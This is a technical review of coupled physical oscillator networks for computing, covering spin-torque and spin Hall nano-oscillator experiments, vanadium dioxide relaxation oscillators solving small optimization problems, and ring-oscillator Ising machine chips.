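Magnetic oscillators can affect one another through wires, spin waves or magnetic fields. A wire carries the microwave current from one junction to another, where it exerts a small oscillating torque. Wires work over any distance, and a circuit along the way can amplify, weaken or delay the signal. But they need a strong signal, which Kumar and colleagues note only tunnel junctions have supplied so far.

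Spin waves are ripples in a film's magnetization that couple oscillators sharing the film. They are usually the dominant coupling at separations up to about a micrometre, though magnetic fields outweigh them below about 100 nanometres. Their delay grows with distance, so the locking range alternately widens and shrinks as the spacing increases, and even close neighbours can fail to lock at some frequencies. Magnetic fields can also couple oscillators that don't share a film, but their effect falls with the cube of the distance.

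In 2005 two groups independently locked pairs of spin-torque oscillators, in one case half a micrometre apart. Later experiments used beams of spin waves to lock five oscillators and wires to lock eight.

### Recognizing vowels

The best-known computing experiment with these devices was published in *Nature* in 2018 as *Vowel recognition with four coupled spin-torque nano-oscillators*. According to the 2017 preprint, Romera, Talatchian and colleagues connected four tunnel junctions in series with millimetre-long wires. Each junction was a disc 375 nanometres across in which the free layer's magnetization curled into a vortex. A current made the vortex core orbit the disc's centre at a few hundred megahertz.

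The data were recordings of seven English vowels spoken by 37 women. Each recording was described by twelve numbers, which were the three lowest resonant frequencies of the voice, called formants, at four moments. A computer combined these into two microwave frequencies, A and B, between 325 and 380 MHz. A metal strip above the oscillators then applied signals at both frequencies as weak magnetic fields.

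The pattern of locking indicated the vowel. For example, if oscillator 1 locked to A and oscillator 3 to B, the vowel was "ae"; if oscillator 4 locked to B and no others locked, it was "iy". A spectrum analyser measured the oscillators' frequencies, and the computer counted an oscillator as locked if its frequency was within 0.5 MHz of an input's.

Training shifted the oscillators' natural frequencies until each vowel produced its assigned pattern. At each step, the team applied one example of every vowel. If any produced the wrong pattern, the computer calculated which oscillators should have been closer to which inputs and changed their currents by 0.1 milliamps to move them closer. The currents stopped improving after 48 steps, or about 350 vowel presentations.

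The team trained on four fifths of the recordings and tested on the rest, doing this five times with a different fifth held back each time. The average score on the held-back vowels was 84.3 percent, compared with 14 percent for guessing. Simulated oscillators without noise reached 89 percent.

Romera and colleagues stress that this took only 30 trained parameters. A conventional multilayer perceptron, a network of simple units in layers, scored below 65 percent with 27 parameters and 97 percent with many more. But 26 of the 30 parameters were weights that turned formants into microwave frequencies, which the computer fitted in advance to a measured map of the oscillators' locking patterns. Only the other four, the currents, were hardware settings.

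The comparison also puts the perceptron at some disadvantage. With 27 parameters it has one hidden unit, so it must distinguish seven vowels using a single number, whereas the oscillators receive two. The next larger perceptron, with two hidden units, has 47 parameters.

The team kept the oscillators' natural frequencies far enough apart that they did not lock to one another in this experiment, so each answer came from injection locking to the inputs. Mutual coupling still helped by widening the range over which each oscillator locked to an input, and stronger coupling gave higher scores in simulations.

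The oscillators also used more energy than an ordinary digital circuit would. Each used about 3 picojoules per cycle, while the team estimated that a digital circuit could do all the oscillators' work for one classification with 2.2 picojoules. The case for saving energy depends on projected 10-nanometre devices that would use 30,000 times less per cycle. *Giant voltage-controlled modulation of spin Hall nano-oscillator damping*, a paper on controlling such devices by voltage, adds that tuning each oscillator by its current is neither efficient nor ideal for large networks.

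Magnetic oscillators can also recognize speech without synchronization. *Neuromorphic Spintronics* (Grollier, Querlioz and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which a single oscillator emulated 400 artificial neurons, one after another, and recognized spoken digits with up to 99.6 percent accuracy. The method relied on the oscillator's nonlinear response and on its brief memory of earlier inputs, which it has because its amplitude takes a short time to settle.

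### Binding three events

Much of the same team then built a network whose output did depend on mutual locking (Romera, Talatchian and colleagues, 2022, *Binding events through the mutual synchronization of spintronic nano-neurons*). They took the principle from work by Hopfield and the neuroscientist Carlos Brody. Three events happen at different times, and each starts a slow change in the frequency of its own oscillator. With suitable starting frequencies and rates of change, the three frequencies meet only if the events had the right spacing in time. The oscillators then lock briefly, which signals that the sequence has occurred.

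In the invented task, a mouse encounters four cheeses, and each cheese makes three of the mouse's neurons fire in a characteristic sequence. The firing times were vowel formants from the earlier experiment, converted into delays, with ten sequences for each cheese.

Three tunnel junctions, again connected by wires, had a mutual locking range of 5 MHz. The team first found a set of currents at which all three locked, then chose ramps that would reach those currents together for a typical sequence of the target cheese. The network set to detect Cheddar handled its first example like this:

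| | Oscillator 1 | Oscillator 2 | Oscillator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event starts the ramp at | 0 s | 400 s | 294 s |
| Starting current | 4.90 mA | 7.51 mA | 5.15 mA |
| Change per second | +2.5 µA | −3.75 µA | +1.875 µA |
| Current at 760 s | 6.80 mA | 6.16 mA | 6.02 mA |
| Current for locking | 6.8 mA | 6.2 mA | 6.0 mA |

After nearly 13 minutes, all three currents were close to the required values. The oscillators locked, and their combined output peaked at 0.743 microwatts, compared with 0.43 for the same three running independently. The voltages of locked oscillators stay in step and reinforce one another, so the jump in power shows that they had locked. The computer reported a detection when the power passed 0.608 microwatts and the three frequencies were equal.

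A typical Brie sequence has its second and third events at about 308 and 464 seconds. On the Cheddar ramps, these timings would leave oscillators 2 and 3 at 5.8 and 5.7 milliamps at 760 seconds, too far from the required values to lock.

The team set the network for each cheese in turn and presented all 40 sequences each time:

| Cheese to detect | Detected, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 30 | Correct responses |
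|---|---|---|---|
| Cheddar | 9 | 0 | 97.5% |
| Stilton | 8 | 0 | 95% |
| Brie | 10 | 3 | 92.5% |
| Cheshire | 7 | 0 | 92.5% |

Overall, 94 percent of the responses were correct, against 96 percent for simulated oscillators that were identical and free of noise. A detector that never responded would have scored 75 percent, because three quarters of the correct answers were "no". The counts of hits and false alarms are therefore more informative. The network caught 34 of the 40 targets and raised 3 false alarms in 120 chances. A perceptron with three trained numbers scored 93.3 percent, about two fewer correct responses in 160 than the hardware network. The team describes no separate test set for the hardware, so the scores show how well the ramps fitted these 40 sequences.

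The preprint of *Binding events through the mutual synchronization of spintronic nano-neurons* (Romera, Talatchian and colleagues, 2020) reported the same ramps and detections. It says that the team chose the slopes to satisfy several practical constraints, whereas in the published version the slopes started at random values and a simple rule corrected them after each mistake. The published version also adds the perceptron and simulations in which the timing of the events varied more. The oscillators did better than the perceptron when the variation was moderate and worse when it was large.

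In neuroscience, binding is the process by which a brain combines signals from different sources into one concept, and some neuroscientists attribute it to synchronized neurons. In this experiment, binding meant that three oscillators locked briefly when three events had roughly the right spacing in time. The lock indicated only whether the timing matched, and it did not combine any features of the cheese. Each new target required new ramps.

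The hardware test took hundreds of seconds per sequence because the laboratory procedure was slow. The oscillators themselves completed more than 100 billion cycles during each ramp. Romera and colleagues expect that recognition could take tens of nanoseconds, since other experiments have tuned and synchronized such devices that quickly.

### An array of 105,000

Networks that lock through spin waves have grown much larger. For several years, the record for a two-dimensional array was 64 spin Hall oscillators. *Two-dimensional mutual synchronization in spin Hall nano-oscillator arrays* (2018) reports that eight-by-eight arrays locked completely only at the smallest size tested, and that ten-by-ten arrays never did. *Robust mutual synchronization in long spin Hall nano-oscillator chains* (2023) reports that chains of more than 21 oscillators could lock fully but tended to break up into separately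 synchronized groups.

Behera, Chaurasiya and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra-large mutually synchronized networks of 10 nm spin Hall nano-oscillators*, raised the number of synchronized oscillators to 105,000. They shrank the necks to 10 nanometres and placed them 24 nanometres apart, which strengthened the coupling. They used a tungsten–tantalum alloy that needs less current. They chose a silicon base that conducts heat away because oscillators at different temperatures run at different frequencies. The largest array has 700 rows of 150 oscillators and would fit in a rectangle of about 4 by 17 micrometres.

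One direct current drives the whole array. Neighbouring necks exchange spin waves through the shared film, and at this spacing their magnetic fields should also contribute to the coupling. Necks near the two short edges oscillate with smaller amplitude because part of their wave energy escapes into film that isn't oscillating.

The main evidence for locking comes from the microwave signal of the array as a whole. Unsynchronized oscillators would produce many overlapping peaks, but the arrays produced a single sharp one. Its width was inversely proportional to the number of oscillators, as theory predicts for a fully locked group. The sharpest signal, at 26.2 GHz, was only 25 kHz wide and came from an array of 48,750 slightly larger oscillators. The strongest signal, from 37,500 oscillators, was only 9 nanowatts, about an eightieth of what the three tunnel junctions in the cheese experiment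 produced when locked.

Behera and colleagues also mapped the strength of the spin waves with Brillouin light scattering, which detects them from small shifts in the colour of reflected laser light. The laser spot was about 300 nanometres wide and covered some 120 oscillators at once. The maps therefore show that the whole array was active, but not the phase of any single oscillator.

*Nanosecond phase ordering in ultra-large arrays…*, a conference abstract by Johan Åkerman of the University of Gothenburg, who led the team, reports light-scattering measurements in which 100 oscillators synchronized in 12 nanoseconds and 105,000 in 45. The time grows with the logarithm of the array's size, by about 11 nanoseconds for every tenfold increase. At 26 GHz, 45 nanoseconds is about 1,200 cycles. In July 2026, IIT Bhubaneswar (2026), one of the institutions involved, announced the work's publication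 in *Nature Nanotechnology*.

The experiments measured only how the devices synchronize. The array did not store a pattern, classify an input or solve a problem, although IIT Bhubaneswar's announcement says that the devices can process information extremely quickly. In Shaastra's *In sync with the future* (2026), a magazine feature about the work, Åkerman says, "These arrays are not yet computers." He says the next challenge is to make the interactions programmable.

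In an associative memory the couplings differ from one pair of oscillators to the next, but in the large array the spacing and the films fix them all at nearly the same value, and the array settles into one common rhythm whatever its starting phases. *Scalable and programmable spin Hall nano-oscillator arrays for unconventional computing* (Kumar, 2026) describes a step towards programmable coupling. It reports spin Hall oscillators that can be made to lock either in phase or half a cycle apart by changing the current and the angle of the magnetic field. A stored pattern of +1s and −1s requires both relations, but a memory would also need to set the relation separately for each pair.

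## Vanadium dioxide oscillators

Oscillators made of vanadium dioxide (VO₂) are far slower and noisier than magnetic ones, but an ordinary resistor or capacitor can connect any two of them, so an engineer can choose each connection separately. Networks of eight and nine oscillators connected this way have solved small optimization problems.

### A material with two resistances

Vanadium dioxide is an insulator below about 68 °C and a metal above it. In the cold crystal the vanadium atoms sit in pairs, and an electron needs an extra 0.6 electronvolts to carry current. At the transition the pairs separate, the crystal changes shape and this energy gap closes. *Vertex coloring of graphs via phase dynamics of coupled oscillatory networks* (2016) reports that the resistivity changes by up to five orders of magnitude. The review *Vanadium Dioxide* (2016) includes microscope photographs of a film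 changing colour as it switches.

A voltage can also cause the switch, even at room temperature. The current may heat a path through the film, or the growing number of free electrons may trigger the change directly. Maher, Bernini and colleagues (2024), in *Highly reproducible and CMOS-compatible VO2-based oscillators for brain-inspired computing*, say the mechanism is still debated.

The device turns metallic when its voltage rises above an upper threshold, and turns insulating again only when the voltage falls below a lower one. Between the two thresholds, it stays in whichever state it was already in. *Monolithically Integrated VO2 Mott Oscillators for Energy-Efficient Spiking Neurons* (Bersano, Masserey and colleagues, 2026) describes a device with thresholds of 0.53 and 0.23 volts. Its resistance is about 21 kΩ when insulating and 2 kΩ when metallic, a much smaller change than the best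 crystals show.

### The circuit and its period

The oscillator needs one device, a capacitor connected across it, and a resistor between them and a steady supply:

1. While the device is insulating, the supply charges the capacitor through the resistor, and the voltage rises.
2. At the upper threshold the device turns metallic, and the capacitor discharges through it.
3. At the lower threshold the device turns insulating, and charging starts again.

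This is the neon-lamp circuit with a vanadium dioxide device in place of the lamp. It oscillates only if the device cannot settle in either state. If the device stayed in one state, its voltage would settle at V₀R/(R + Rₛ), where V₀ is the supply voltage, R the device's resistance in that state and Rₛ the series resistance. This voltage must be above the upper threshold for the insulating state and below the lower threshold for the metallic state.

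Pollner, Török and colleagues (2025), in *VO2 oscillator circuits optimized for ultrafast, 100 MHz-range operation*, give realistic values: 28 kΩ when insulating, 180 Ω when metallic, thresholds of 2.4 and 0.45 volts, and a 5-volt supply. The series resistor then decides what happens:

| Series resistor | Resting voltage, insulating | Resting voltage, metallic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kΩ | 4.8 V | 0.76 V | Stays metallic |
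| 22 kΩ | 2.8 V | 0.04 V | Oscillates |
| 40 kΩ | 2.1 V | 0.02 V | Stays insulating |

Any value between about 1.8 and 30 kΩ works.

The period follows from the way a capacitor charges. Its voltage approaches the resting value exponentially, with a time constant τ equal to resistance times capacitance. Adding the charging and discharging times gives

T = τ₁ ln[(V₁ − V_L)/(V₁ − V_H)] + τ₂ ln[(V_H − V₂)/(V_L − V₂)]

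V_H and V_L are the thresholds, and V₁ and V₂ are the resting voltages in the insulating and metallic states. Each τ uses the resistance of the device and the series resistor in parallel. With the 22 kΩ resistor, this is 12.3 kΩ during charging and 179 Ω during discharging. With a 100-picofarad capacitor, charging takes 2.18 microseconds and discharging takes 0.03 microseconds. The oscillator therefore runs at about 450 kHz, and charging takes up 355 degrees of each 360-degree cycle.

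A vanadium dioxide oscillator runs faster with a smaller capacitor, up to a point. Pollner and colleagues reached 167 MHz, up from the previous record of 9 MHz, by confining the switching to a spot about 30 nanometres wide and leaving out the capacitor. They think a much higher frequency is unrealistic because the material takes a few nanoseconds to become insulating again. When they moved the resistor closer to the device, the voltage changed too quickly for the switching to finish, and the circuit stopped oscillating. Adding a 1-picofarad capacitor slowed the circuit and restored the oscillation.

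### Positive and negative connections

A capacitor between two oscillators passes on changes in voltage, and the sharpest change is the discharge. Suppose a 1-picofarad capacitor joins two of the 450 kHz oscillators, A and B, and A is slightly ahead. When A discharges, its voltage drops by 1.95 volts, which pulls B's voltage down by about 0.02 volts. If B has reached 2.3 volts, it is charging slowly and needs 48 nanoseconds to make up the loss. B then discharges and pulls A down by the same amount, but A has only just begun to charge, so its voltage is rising fast and it loses only 13 nanoseconds. The capacitor therefore acts as a negative connection, increasing A's lead until the oscillators are half a cycle apart, where the two delays are equal.

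A resistor between two oscillators carries current from the higher voltage to the lower one while they differ. This tends to equalize the voltages and bring the oscillators into step, so the resistor acts as a positive connection.

Dutta, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *An Ising Hamiltonian Solver using Stochastic Phase-Transition Nano-Oscillators*, tested both capacitive and resistive coupling. They also injected a signal at twice the oscillators' frequency, which leaves each oscillator only two stable phases, half a cycle apart. With very weak coupling, a pair ended up in step about as often as in opposition. Stronger capacitive coupling made opposition almost certain, and lower coupling resistances made the pair more likely to end up in step.

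Resistors are the less dependable of the two. When the leading oscillator discharges, the resistor also drains the one behind it, which is close to its threshold and easily delayed. If the coupling is weak, this delay can push the two further out of phase. *Solving combinatorial optimization problems with coupled VO2 oscillators*, Negrini's master's thesis from IBM's research laboratory in Zurich, cites an earlier experiment in which a low resistance put two oscillators in phase and a high one put them in antiphase. Negrini's own pair never locked in phase. A 10 kΩ resistor passed so much current that one device stuck in the metallic state and the other in the insulating state. At 40 to 50 kΩ both oscillated well, but not in phase. Negrini suspects the cause is stray capacitance between neighbouring devices, which would act as a negative connection.

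Bersano and colleagues synchronized two oscillators on a single chip, using a transistor as a coupling resistor of about 343 kΩ. The pair averaged 43 kHz. Each oscillator's frequency varied by about a third from cycle to cycle, but over 5 milliseconds their average frequencies differed by only 0.017 percent and the delay between them stayed nearly constant. Without coupling, two oscillators this variable would soon have drifted out of phase.

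Heat can also couple these devices, because a hot device brings its neighbour closer to switching. Li, Wang and colleagues synchronized closely spaced oscillators this way in *Computational elements based on coupled VO2 oscillators via tunable thermal triggering* (2024). They controlled the coupling with another piece of vanadium dioxide and used it to build simple logic gates.

### Resemblance to a neuron

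A neuron's voltage also builds to a threshold and then discharges in a sudden spike. The voltage in Bersano and colleagues' device swings by about 0.3 volts, the same order of magnitude as a nerve impulse. When they fed it pulses, the number of spikes grew in proportion to the length of the pulse. Near the edge of the device's working range, noise determined when it fired, and the intervals between spikes followed statistical distributions also found in some biological neurons. IMPRS-STNS's *Successful PhD defense of Dr. Zhong Wang* (2026), an announcement from a Max Planck graduate school, mentions vanadium dioxide devices that produce bursts of spikes separated by random gaps.

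The oscillator resembles a neuron in few other ways. Many neurons fire only when others excite them, whereas the oscillator fires for as long as its power supply is on. A neuron combines signals from up to thousands of others, mostly through chemical synapses that work in one direction. A resistor or capacitor connecting oscillators works in both directions, like the direct electrical junctions between some neurons. The oscillator's spikes come from electrons moving through a crystal, while a neuron's come from ions crossing a membrane. The oscillator also spikes far faster, at up to 410 kHz in this device.

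### From comparing to solving

Vanadium dioxide oscillators were first used in computing to measure how similar two numbers are. Each number, such as the brightness of a pixel, sets the natural frequency of one oscillator in a coupled pair. If the numbers are close, the oscillators lock, and the phase difference between them shows how close. *Computing with Dynamical Systems Based on Insulator-Metal-Transition Oscillators* (2016) cites early work that applied such pairs to template matching, which scores how well an input fits a stored example. *Synchronization of pairwise-coupled, identical, relaxation oscillators based on metal-insulator phase transition devices* (2014) models coupled pairs mathematically and tests the model against two real oscillators joined by a resistor and a capacitor in parallel.

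Later work used small networks of oscillators. In *Coupled VO2 Oscillators Circuit as Analog First Layer Filter*, four coupled oscillators carried out five of the filtering operations that image-recognition networks use. A simulated network of nine oscillators, combined with a conventional program, recognized handwritten digits with up to 95 percent accuracy.

Dutta and colleagues (*Nature Electronics*, 2021) used eight oscillators to solve a Max-cut problem. The task is to divide the points of a graph into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. They represented each point with an oscillator and each link with a capacitor, so linked oscillators tended towards opposite phases. The graph had 12 links, of which at most 10 can run between the groups.

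Only 30 percent of runs found the best division when the team applied the injected signal at full strength from the start, because the signal fixed the phases too early. The success rate rose to 96 percent when they increased the signal gradually over more than 600 cycles, which gave noise time to move the network out of poor arrangements. The network achieved this despite stray capacitance of around 22 picofarads in the circuit board, compared with 56 in the intended connections. The paper's results for 100 oscillators, and its claim that the system uses a fifth of the energy of a rival analog machine, come from simulation.

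Maher, Jiménez and colleagues (2024), in *A CMOS-compatible oscillation-based VO2 Ising machine solver*, moved to devices on silicon, made by methods that suit ordinary chip production. They tried three kinds of problem:

| Problem | Oscillators | Cycles to settle | Runs that found the best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph coloring | 3–6 | Up to 10 | Not given as a rate |
| Max-cut, repeated runs | 6–9 | Up to 15 | Over 62% for the densest graph, over 42% with nine oscillators |
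| Max-3SAT | 6–9 | Up to 23 | Up to 75%, with six oscillators |

Graph colouring, applied to a map, means giving neighbouring countries different colours while using as few colours as possible. A capacitor for each border pushed the oscillators for neighbouring countries apart in phase, and countries with similar phases received the same colour. On the maps of Central Europe and South America, the phases within one colour group still differed by about 30 degrees. These circuits relied only on the coupling between oscillators and needed no injected signal. For Max-cut, the team added a signal at twice the oscillators' frequency, and for Max-3SAT they also added a reference signal at the oscillators' own frequency. Max-cut worked poorly on a graph with fewer than 40 percent of the possible links.

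Max-3SAT asks for the settings of true-or-false variables that satisfy the most clauses, each clause being a choice of three conditions. The six-oscillator problem was this:

(x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) and (x₁ or x₂ or not x₃)

Six of the eight possible settings satisfy both clauses, so random guessing would also be right 75 percent of the time. The network's encoding made the problem harder, because it used one oscillator for each condition rather than for each variable. Only 7 of its 64 two-phase arrangements represent a full solution, so the network did much better than random phases would have.

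The oscillators settled within 25 cycles, but they ran at about 2 kHz, so the slowest answers took around 11.5 milliseconds. An ordinary computer can check all 256 possible divisions of a nine-point graph in far less time. Maher and colleagues project that smaller devices running at 30 MHz would need about a microsecond.

### Programmable connections

Each of these problems required different capacitors, wired by hand. IBM Zurich has since worked on connecting oscillators with resistive memory, the programmable cells that Choi and colleagues used to couple transistor oscillators. *Computing with Vanadium Dioxide Oscillator Networks* (Karg, Maher and colleagues, 2025) describes combining these cells with vanadium dioxide so that a network can be reprogrammed and its coupling strengths finely adjusted.

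Negrini's thesis, from the 2025–26 academic year, describes one such network in detail. Its four oscillators, joined through memory cells and capacitors in series, locked at just over 16 kHz and found the best cut of two graphs, a square and a graph with one point linked to the other three. Both graphs can be split into two groups of points with every link running between the groups, so no connection conflicts with another. All the memory cells stayed in their low-resistance state, so the experiment showed that they can carry the coupling, but not that reprogramming them can switch the network from one problem to another.

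Fine adjustment proved difficult. Negrini varied the resistance between two oscillators from 1 to 30 kΩ, using ordinary resistors in place of the memory cells, and found no steady trend in their phase difference. Temperature seemed to affect the phase difference more than resistance did. When memory cells are used, the oscillators' voltage swings can overwrite the stored resistance, according to Choi, van Bodegraven and colleagues (2025) in *A Scalable Oscillatory Neural Network Architecture Using Analog Resistive Memory*.

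### Variation, heat and wear

Vanadium dioxide films usually consist of many small grains, which switch at slightly different temperatures. Vanadium also forms several other oxides, some of which can end up in the film. Devices of the same design therefore have different thresholds. In the 450 kHz oscillator, an upper threshold 5 percent too high lengthens the period by 20 percent, and one 10 percent too high lengthens it by half, because the voltage is rising slowly by the time it nears the threshold.

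Maher, Bernini and colleagues reduced the variation by growing the film on a layer of hafnium oxide, and ran seven nearly identical oscillators at once. The preprint *Highly Reproducible and CMOS-compatible VO2-based Oscillators for Brain-inspired Computing* (2024) reports that thresholds still differed by up to 10 percent between devices, but the team preferred less than 5 percent for networks. Increasing the coupling to compensate can stop the oscillation or destroy a device. Negrini instead adjusted each series resistor until the frequencies matched. *Networks of Coupled VO2 Oscillators for Neuromorphic Computing*, a doctoral thesis, describes a device that contacts a single grain and has one sharp transition.

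Heat lowers both thresholds, which can stop the circuit from meeting the condition for oscillation. In Negrini's device, warming from 251 to 268 K lowered the upper threshold from between 1.7 and 1.8 volts to below 1.5 volts. The measurements of Bersano and colleagues imply that their device oscillates at room temperature only when the supply current is between about 17 and 29 microamps. At a fixed current, its frequency rose and then fell as the chip warmed from 25 °C, and by 45 °C it was firing at random. IBM's nine-oscillator experiments avoided the problem by running at 220 K, or −53 °C. A working computer chip can get hotter than 68 °C, and above that temperature plain vanadium dioxide would stay metallic. Karg and colleagues say that adding other elements can raise the transition temperature by 20 °C or more.

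Vanadium dioxide devices reportedly survive more than 10¹² cycles. An oscillator would take about 16 years to complete that many cycles at 2 kHz, but less than three hours at 100 MHz. The fast oscillators that would make these networks competitive therefore need to survive far more cycles than the slow ones used to solve problems so far.

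## Transistor oscillators and Ising machines

Engineers can also build oscillators from ordinary transistors, which chip factories already produce in huge numbers. They have built networks of nearly 2,000 transistor oscillators, while the vanadium dioxide networks that have solved problems had at most nine oscillators. The main use of transistor oscillator networks is optimization, and a network used this way is called an oscillator Ising machine. Each oscillator settles into one of two phases, and the pattern of phases encodes an answer.

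### Ring oscillators

An inverter is a small circuit, usually of two transistors, whose output is high when its input is low and low when its input is high. A ring oscillator is an odd number of inverters connected in a loop. In a loop of three, suppose the first output goes high. A moment later the second goes low, and then the third goes high. The third output is also the first inverter's input, so the first output goes low, and the opposite change travels round the loop. With an odd number of inverters, no steady combination of high and low outputs is consistent with every inverter, so the switching never stops. A loop with an even number can settle into a steady state, and a loop of two is a standard memory cell.

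A change has to go round the loop twice before every voltage returns to its starting value, so the period is twice the number of inverters times the delay of each. Five inverters with a delay of 0.1 nanoseconds each have a period of 1 nanosecond, or a frequency of 1 GHz.

Coupling two rings changes when they switch, as *A Probabilistic Behavioral RTL Simulation Framework for Probabilistic Compute Fabrics* (2026) describes. Suppose a non-inverting coupler joins matching points on rings A and B, and A is slightly ahead. When A's voltage has gone high and B's has not, the coupler feeds current to B, so B rises sooner. B's low voltage also slows A's rise. The gap shrinks every cycle until the rings switch together. An inverting coupler instead leaves them half a cycle apart. The chip sets the coupling strength by turning on more or fewer transistors in the coupler.

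Real rings do not follow the sine rule exactly. Under that rule, two oscillators push each other equally and in opposite directions, and the proof that the phase energy always falls relies on this. Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Coupling Restores Ising Phase Dynamics in Physical Oscillator Networks*, calculated the actual influence from the waveforms of several circuits and found an extra part that pushes both oscillators the same way. Because of this part, the phase energy may not always fall even when a network has all the right couplings. Delaying the coupling signal by a suitable fraction of a cycle removes most of the extra part. In max-cut runs with nine three-inverter rings, delays around the predicted value gave the best cuts, and other delays gave much worse results.

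### The Ising problem

The Ising model began as a simplified picture of a magnet. Sapatnekar (2025), in *Towards Designing and Deploying Ising Machines*, points out that the name is a misnomer: Wilhelm Lenz formulated the model, and his student Ernst Ising solved the one-dimensional case. Each of N "spins" sᵢ is either +1 or −1, and each pair has a coupling Jᵢⱼ. The energy is

H = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sᵢsⱼ

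The Ising problem is to find the spins that minimize H. If +1 again stands for phase 0 and −1 for phase π, then cos(φⱼ − φᵢ) equals sᵢsⱼ, and H equals the phase energy E. Some problems also need a bias that favours one value of a particular spin. An extra oscillator that always counts as +1 can supply this bias through an ordinary coupling.

Max-cut, the graph-splitting problem that the vanadium dioxide networks solved, translates directly. Set J to −1 for every link and 0 for every other pair. A link then adds 1 to H if its ends are in the same group and subtracts 1 if they are in different groups, so

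H = (number of links) − 2 × (number of links cut)

A square of four points with one diagonal has five links. Grouping the two ends of the diagonal together, and the remaining two points together, cuts all four sides and gives H = −3. Splitting the square into left and right halves cuts only three links and gives H = −1.

Other problems need couplings of different sizes. One of Sapatnekar's examples is to divide the numbers 1, 3, 4, 9, 12 and 21 into two sets with the same total. Each number nᵢ has a spin sᵢ, which is +1 in one set and −1 in the other. The difference between the totals is then Σ nᵢsᵢ, and minimizing its square is an Ising problem with couplings proportional to −nᵢnⱼ. One solution is 1, 3 and 21 against 4, 9 and 12, which both total 25. The couplings range in size from 3 to 252. If they were scaled to fit a chip whose couplings run from −14 to +14, the smallest ones would have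 to be rounded to zero.

The general Ising problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method that always solved it would give a fast way to solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed answers are quick to check. Whether such a method exists is the open question known as P versus NP. Ising machines are designed to find good answers quickly, and sometimes the best one, but they aren't guaranteed to find the best one quickly.

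### Forcing two phases

With couplings alone, the phases often settle at values that do not correspond to +1 or −1. For example, the three mutually repelling oscillators described earlier end up 120 degrees apart. *Creating Electronic Oscillator-based Ising Machines without External Injection Locking* (2021) reports measurements of a real circuit in which the phases split into more than two groups.

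The usual remedy is second-harmonic injection, the same double-frequency signal that gave the vanadium dioxide oscillators two stable phases. Suppose an oscillator has locked to this signal at some phase. Shifting the oscillator by half of its own cycle is the same as shifting it by one full cycle of the signal, so the pushes it receives are exactly as before. Every stable phase therefore has a twin half a cycle away. Wang and Roychowdhury used this effect to make a network of oscillators into an Ising machine. The equation becomes

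dφᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sin(φⱼ − φᵢ) − μ sin 2φᵢ

where μ is the strength of the injected signal. On its own, the last term moves any phase within 90 degrees of 0 towards 0, and any other phase towards 180. It also adds μ Σ sin²φᵢ to the phase energy. This penalty is zero at 0 and 180 degrees, so for two-phase arrangements the energy is still H.

The triangle with all three couplings at −1 shows that the value of μ matters. It has eight two-phase arrangements. In six of them, two oscillators share a phase and the third has the opposite phase, which cuts two links and gives the lowest possible H, −1. In the other two, all three share a phase, which cuts no links and gives H = 3.

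To see which arrangements last, disturb each phase by a small amount δᵢ. For small disturbances the equation becomes

dδᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ(δⱼ − δᵢ) − 2μδᵢ

The coefficients on the right form a matrix called the Jacobian, and its eigenvalues are the rates at which different patterns of disturbance grow. An arrangement is stable if every rate is negative.

In a best arrangement, the fastest-growing disturbance moves the two matching oscillators apart, one by d and the other by −d. Their mutual repulsion contributes 2d to the first one's rate of change. The third oscillator pulls the first one back, contributing −d, and the injected signal contributes −2μd. The total is (1 − 2μ)d, so the arrangement is stable when μ is above 0.5. If all three oscillators match, the third pushes the first one further away instead, so the total is (3 − 2μ)d and the arrangement is stable only when μ is above 1.5.

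When μ is between 0.5 and 1.5, the best answers are stable and the worst are not. Below 0.5, no two-phase arrangement is stable. At μ = 0.25, the phases can settle at 48, −48 and 180 degrees. Rounding these to the nearest half-cycle gives a best answer, but nothing ensures that it will in a larger network. Above 1.5, all eight arrangements are stable, and a machine that starts near a bad one stays there.

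Allibhoy and Pasqualetti give this same triangle as a network in which no single μ leaves only the best answers stable, which conflicts with the calculation above. Their description does fit other networks, such as one that combines the triangle with a separate pair of oscillators whose coupling is −0.4. The pair should end up opposite, but the wrong answer, in which both are alike, becomes stable when μ exceeds 0.4. Any μ large enough for the triangle therefore also stabilizes the wrong answer in the pair. Setting μ to 1 for the triangle and 0.2 for the pair leaves only the best answers stable.

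For larger networks, the theory depends on whether some arrangement can satisfy every coupling. *Global Optimization Through Heterogeneous Oscillator Ising Machines* (2025) proves that if one can, a single μ can be set low enough to leave only the best answers stable. If none can, as in hard problems, low-energy arrangements are only more likely to be stable than high-energy ones. Giving each oscillator a different μ improves the odds, even if the values are random. *Mean-Field Oscillator Ising Machines* (Venkatakrishnan, Emerick and colleagues, 2026) studies very large networks in which every pair has the same coupling. It proves that for almost all settings only two-phase arrangements can be stable, so the machine nearly always gives a readable answer, though not necessarily the best one.

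In practice, engineers find the strength by trial, or raise it gradually during a run, as Dutta and colleagues did with vanadium dioxide.

### The chips

Chris Kim's group at the University of Minnesota has built most of the larger ring-oscillator chips over several years. An early one had 560 oscillators, each coupled to its neighbours. In *A Probabilistic Self-annealing Compute Fabric based on 560 Hexagonally Coupled Ring Oscillators*, Ahmed, Chiu and Kim report that the chip's max-cut solutions were 85 to 100 percent as large as the best cut, and that it ran 10,000 to a million times faster than commercial software.

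In 2022 the group built a chip with 1,968 oscillators in a "king's graph", where each oscillator connects to the eight around it, just as a chess king can move to any of the eight squares around it. The chip settled in fewer than 50 cycles, used 42 milliwatts and was up to 95 percent accurate on random problems. *Electronic Ising Machine* (Bowring, Anderdson and Tiffany, 2025) lists its frequency as 1 GHz, so 50 cycles would take 50 nanoseconds.

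Accuracy figures like these look better than they are, because random phases would already be about 67 percent accurate on a king's graph with equal links. A random division cuts half of the links, compared with about three quarters for the best division.

Connecting only neighbours also restricts the problems a chip can handle. If two variables interact but their oscillators are far apart, other oscillators have to act as copies to carry the value across. Six variables that all interact need 30 oscillators on a king's graph. The group's next chip, in 2023, had only 48 oscillators but could couple every pair. It used 105 milliwatts on the most densely connected problem and as little as 16 milliwatts on sparse ones (StatNano, 2023).

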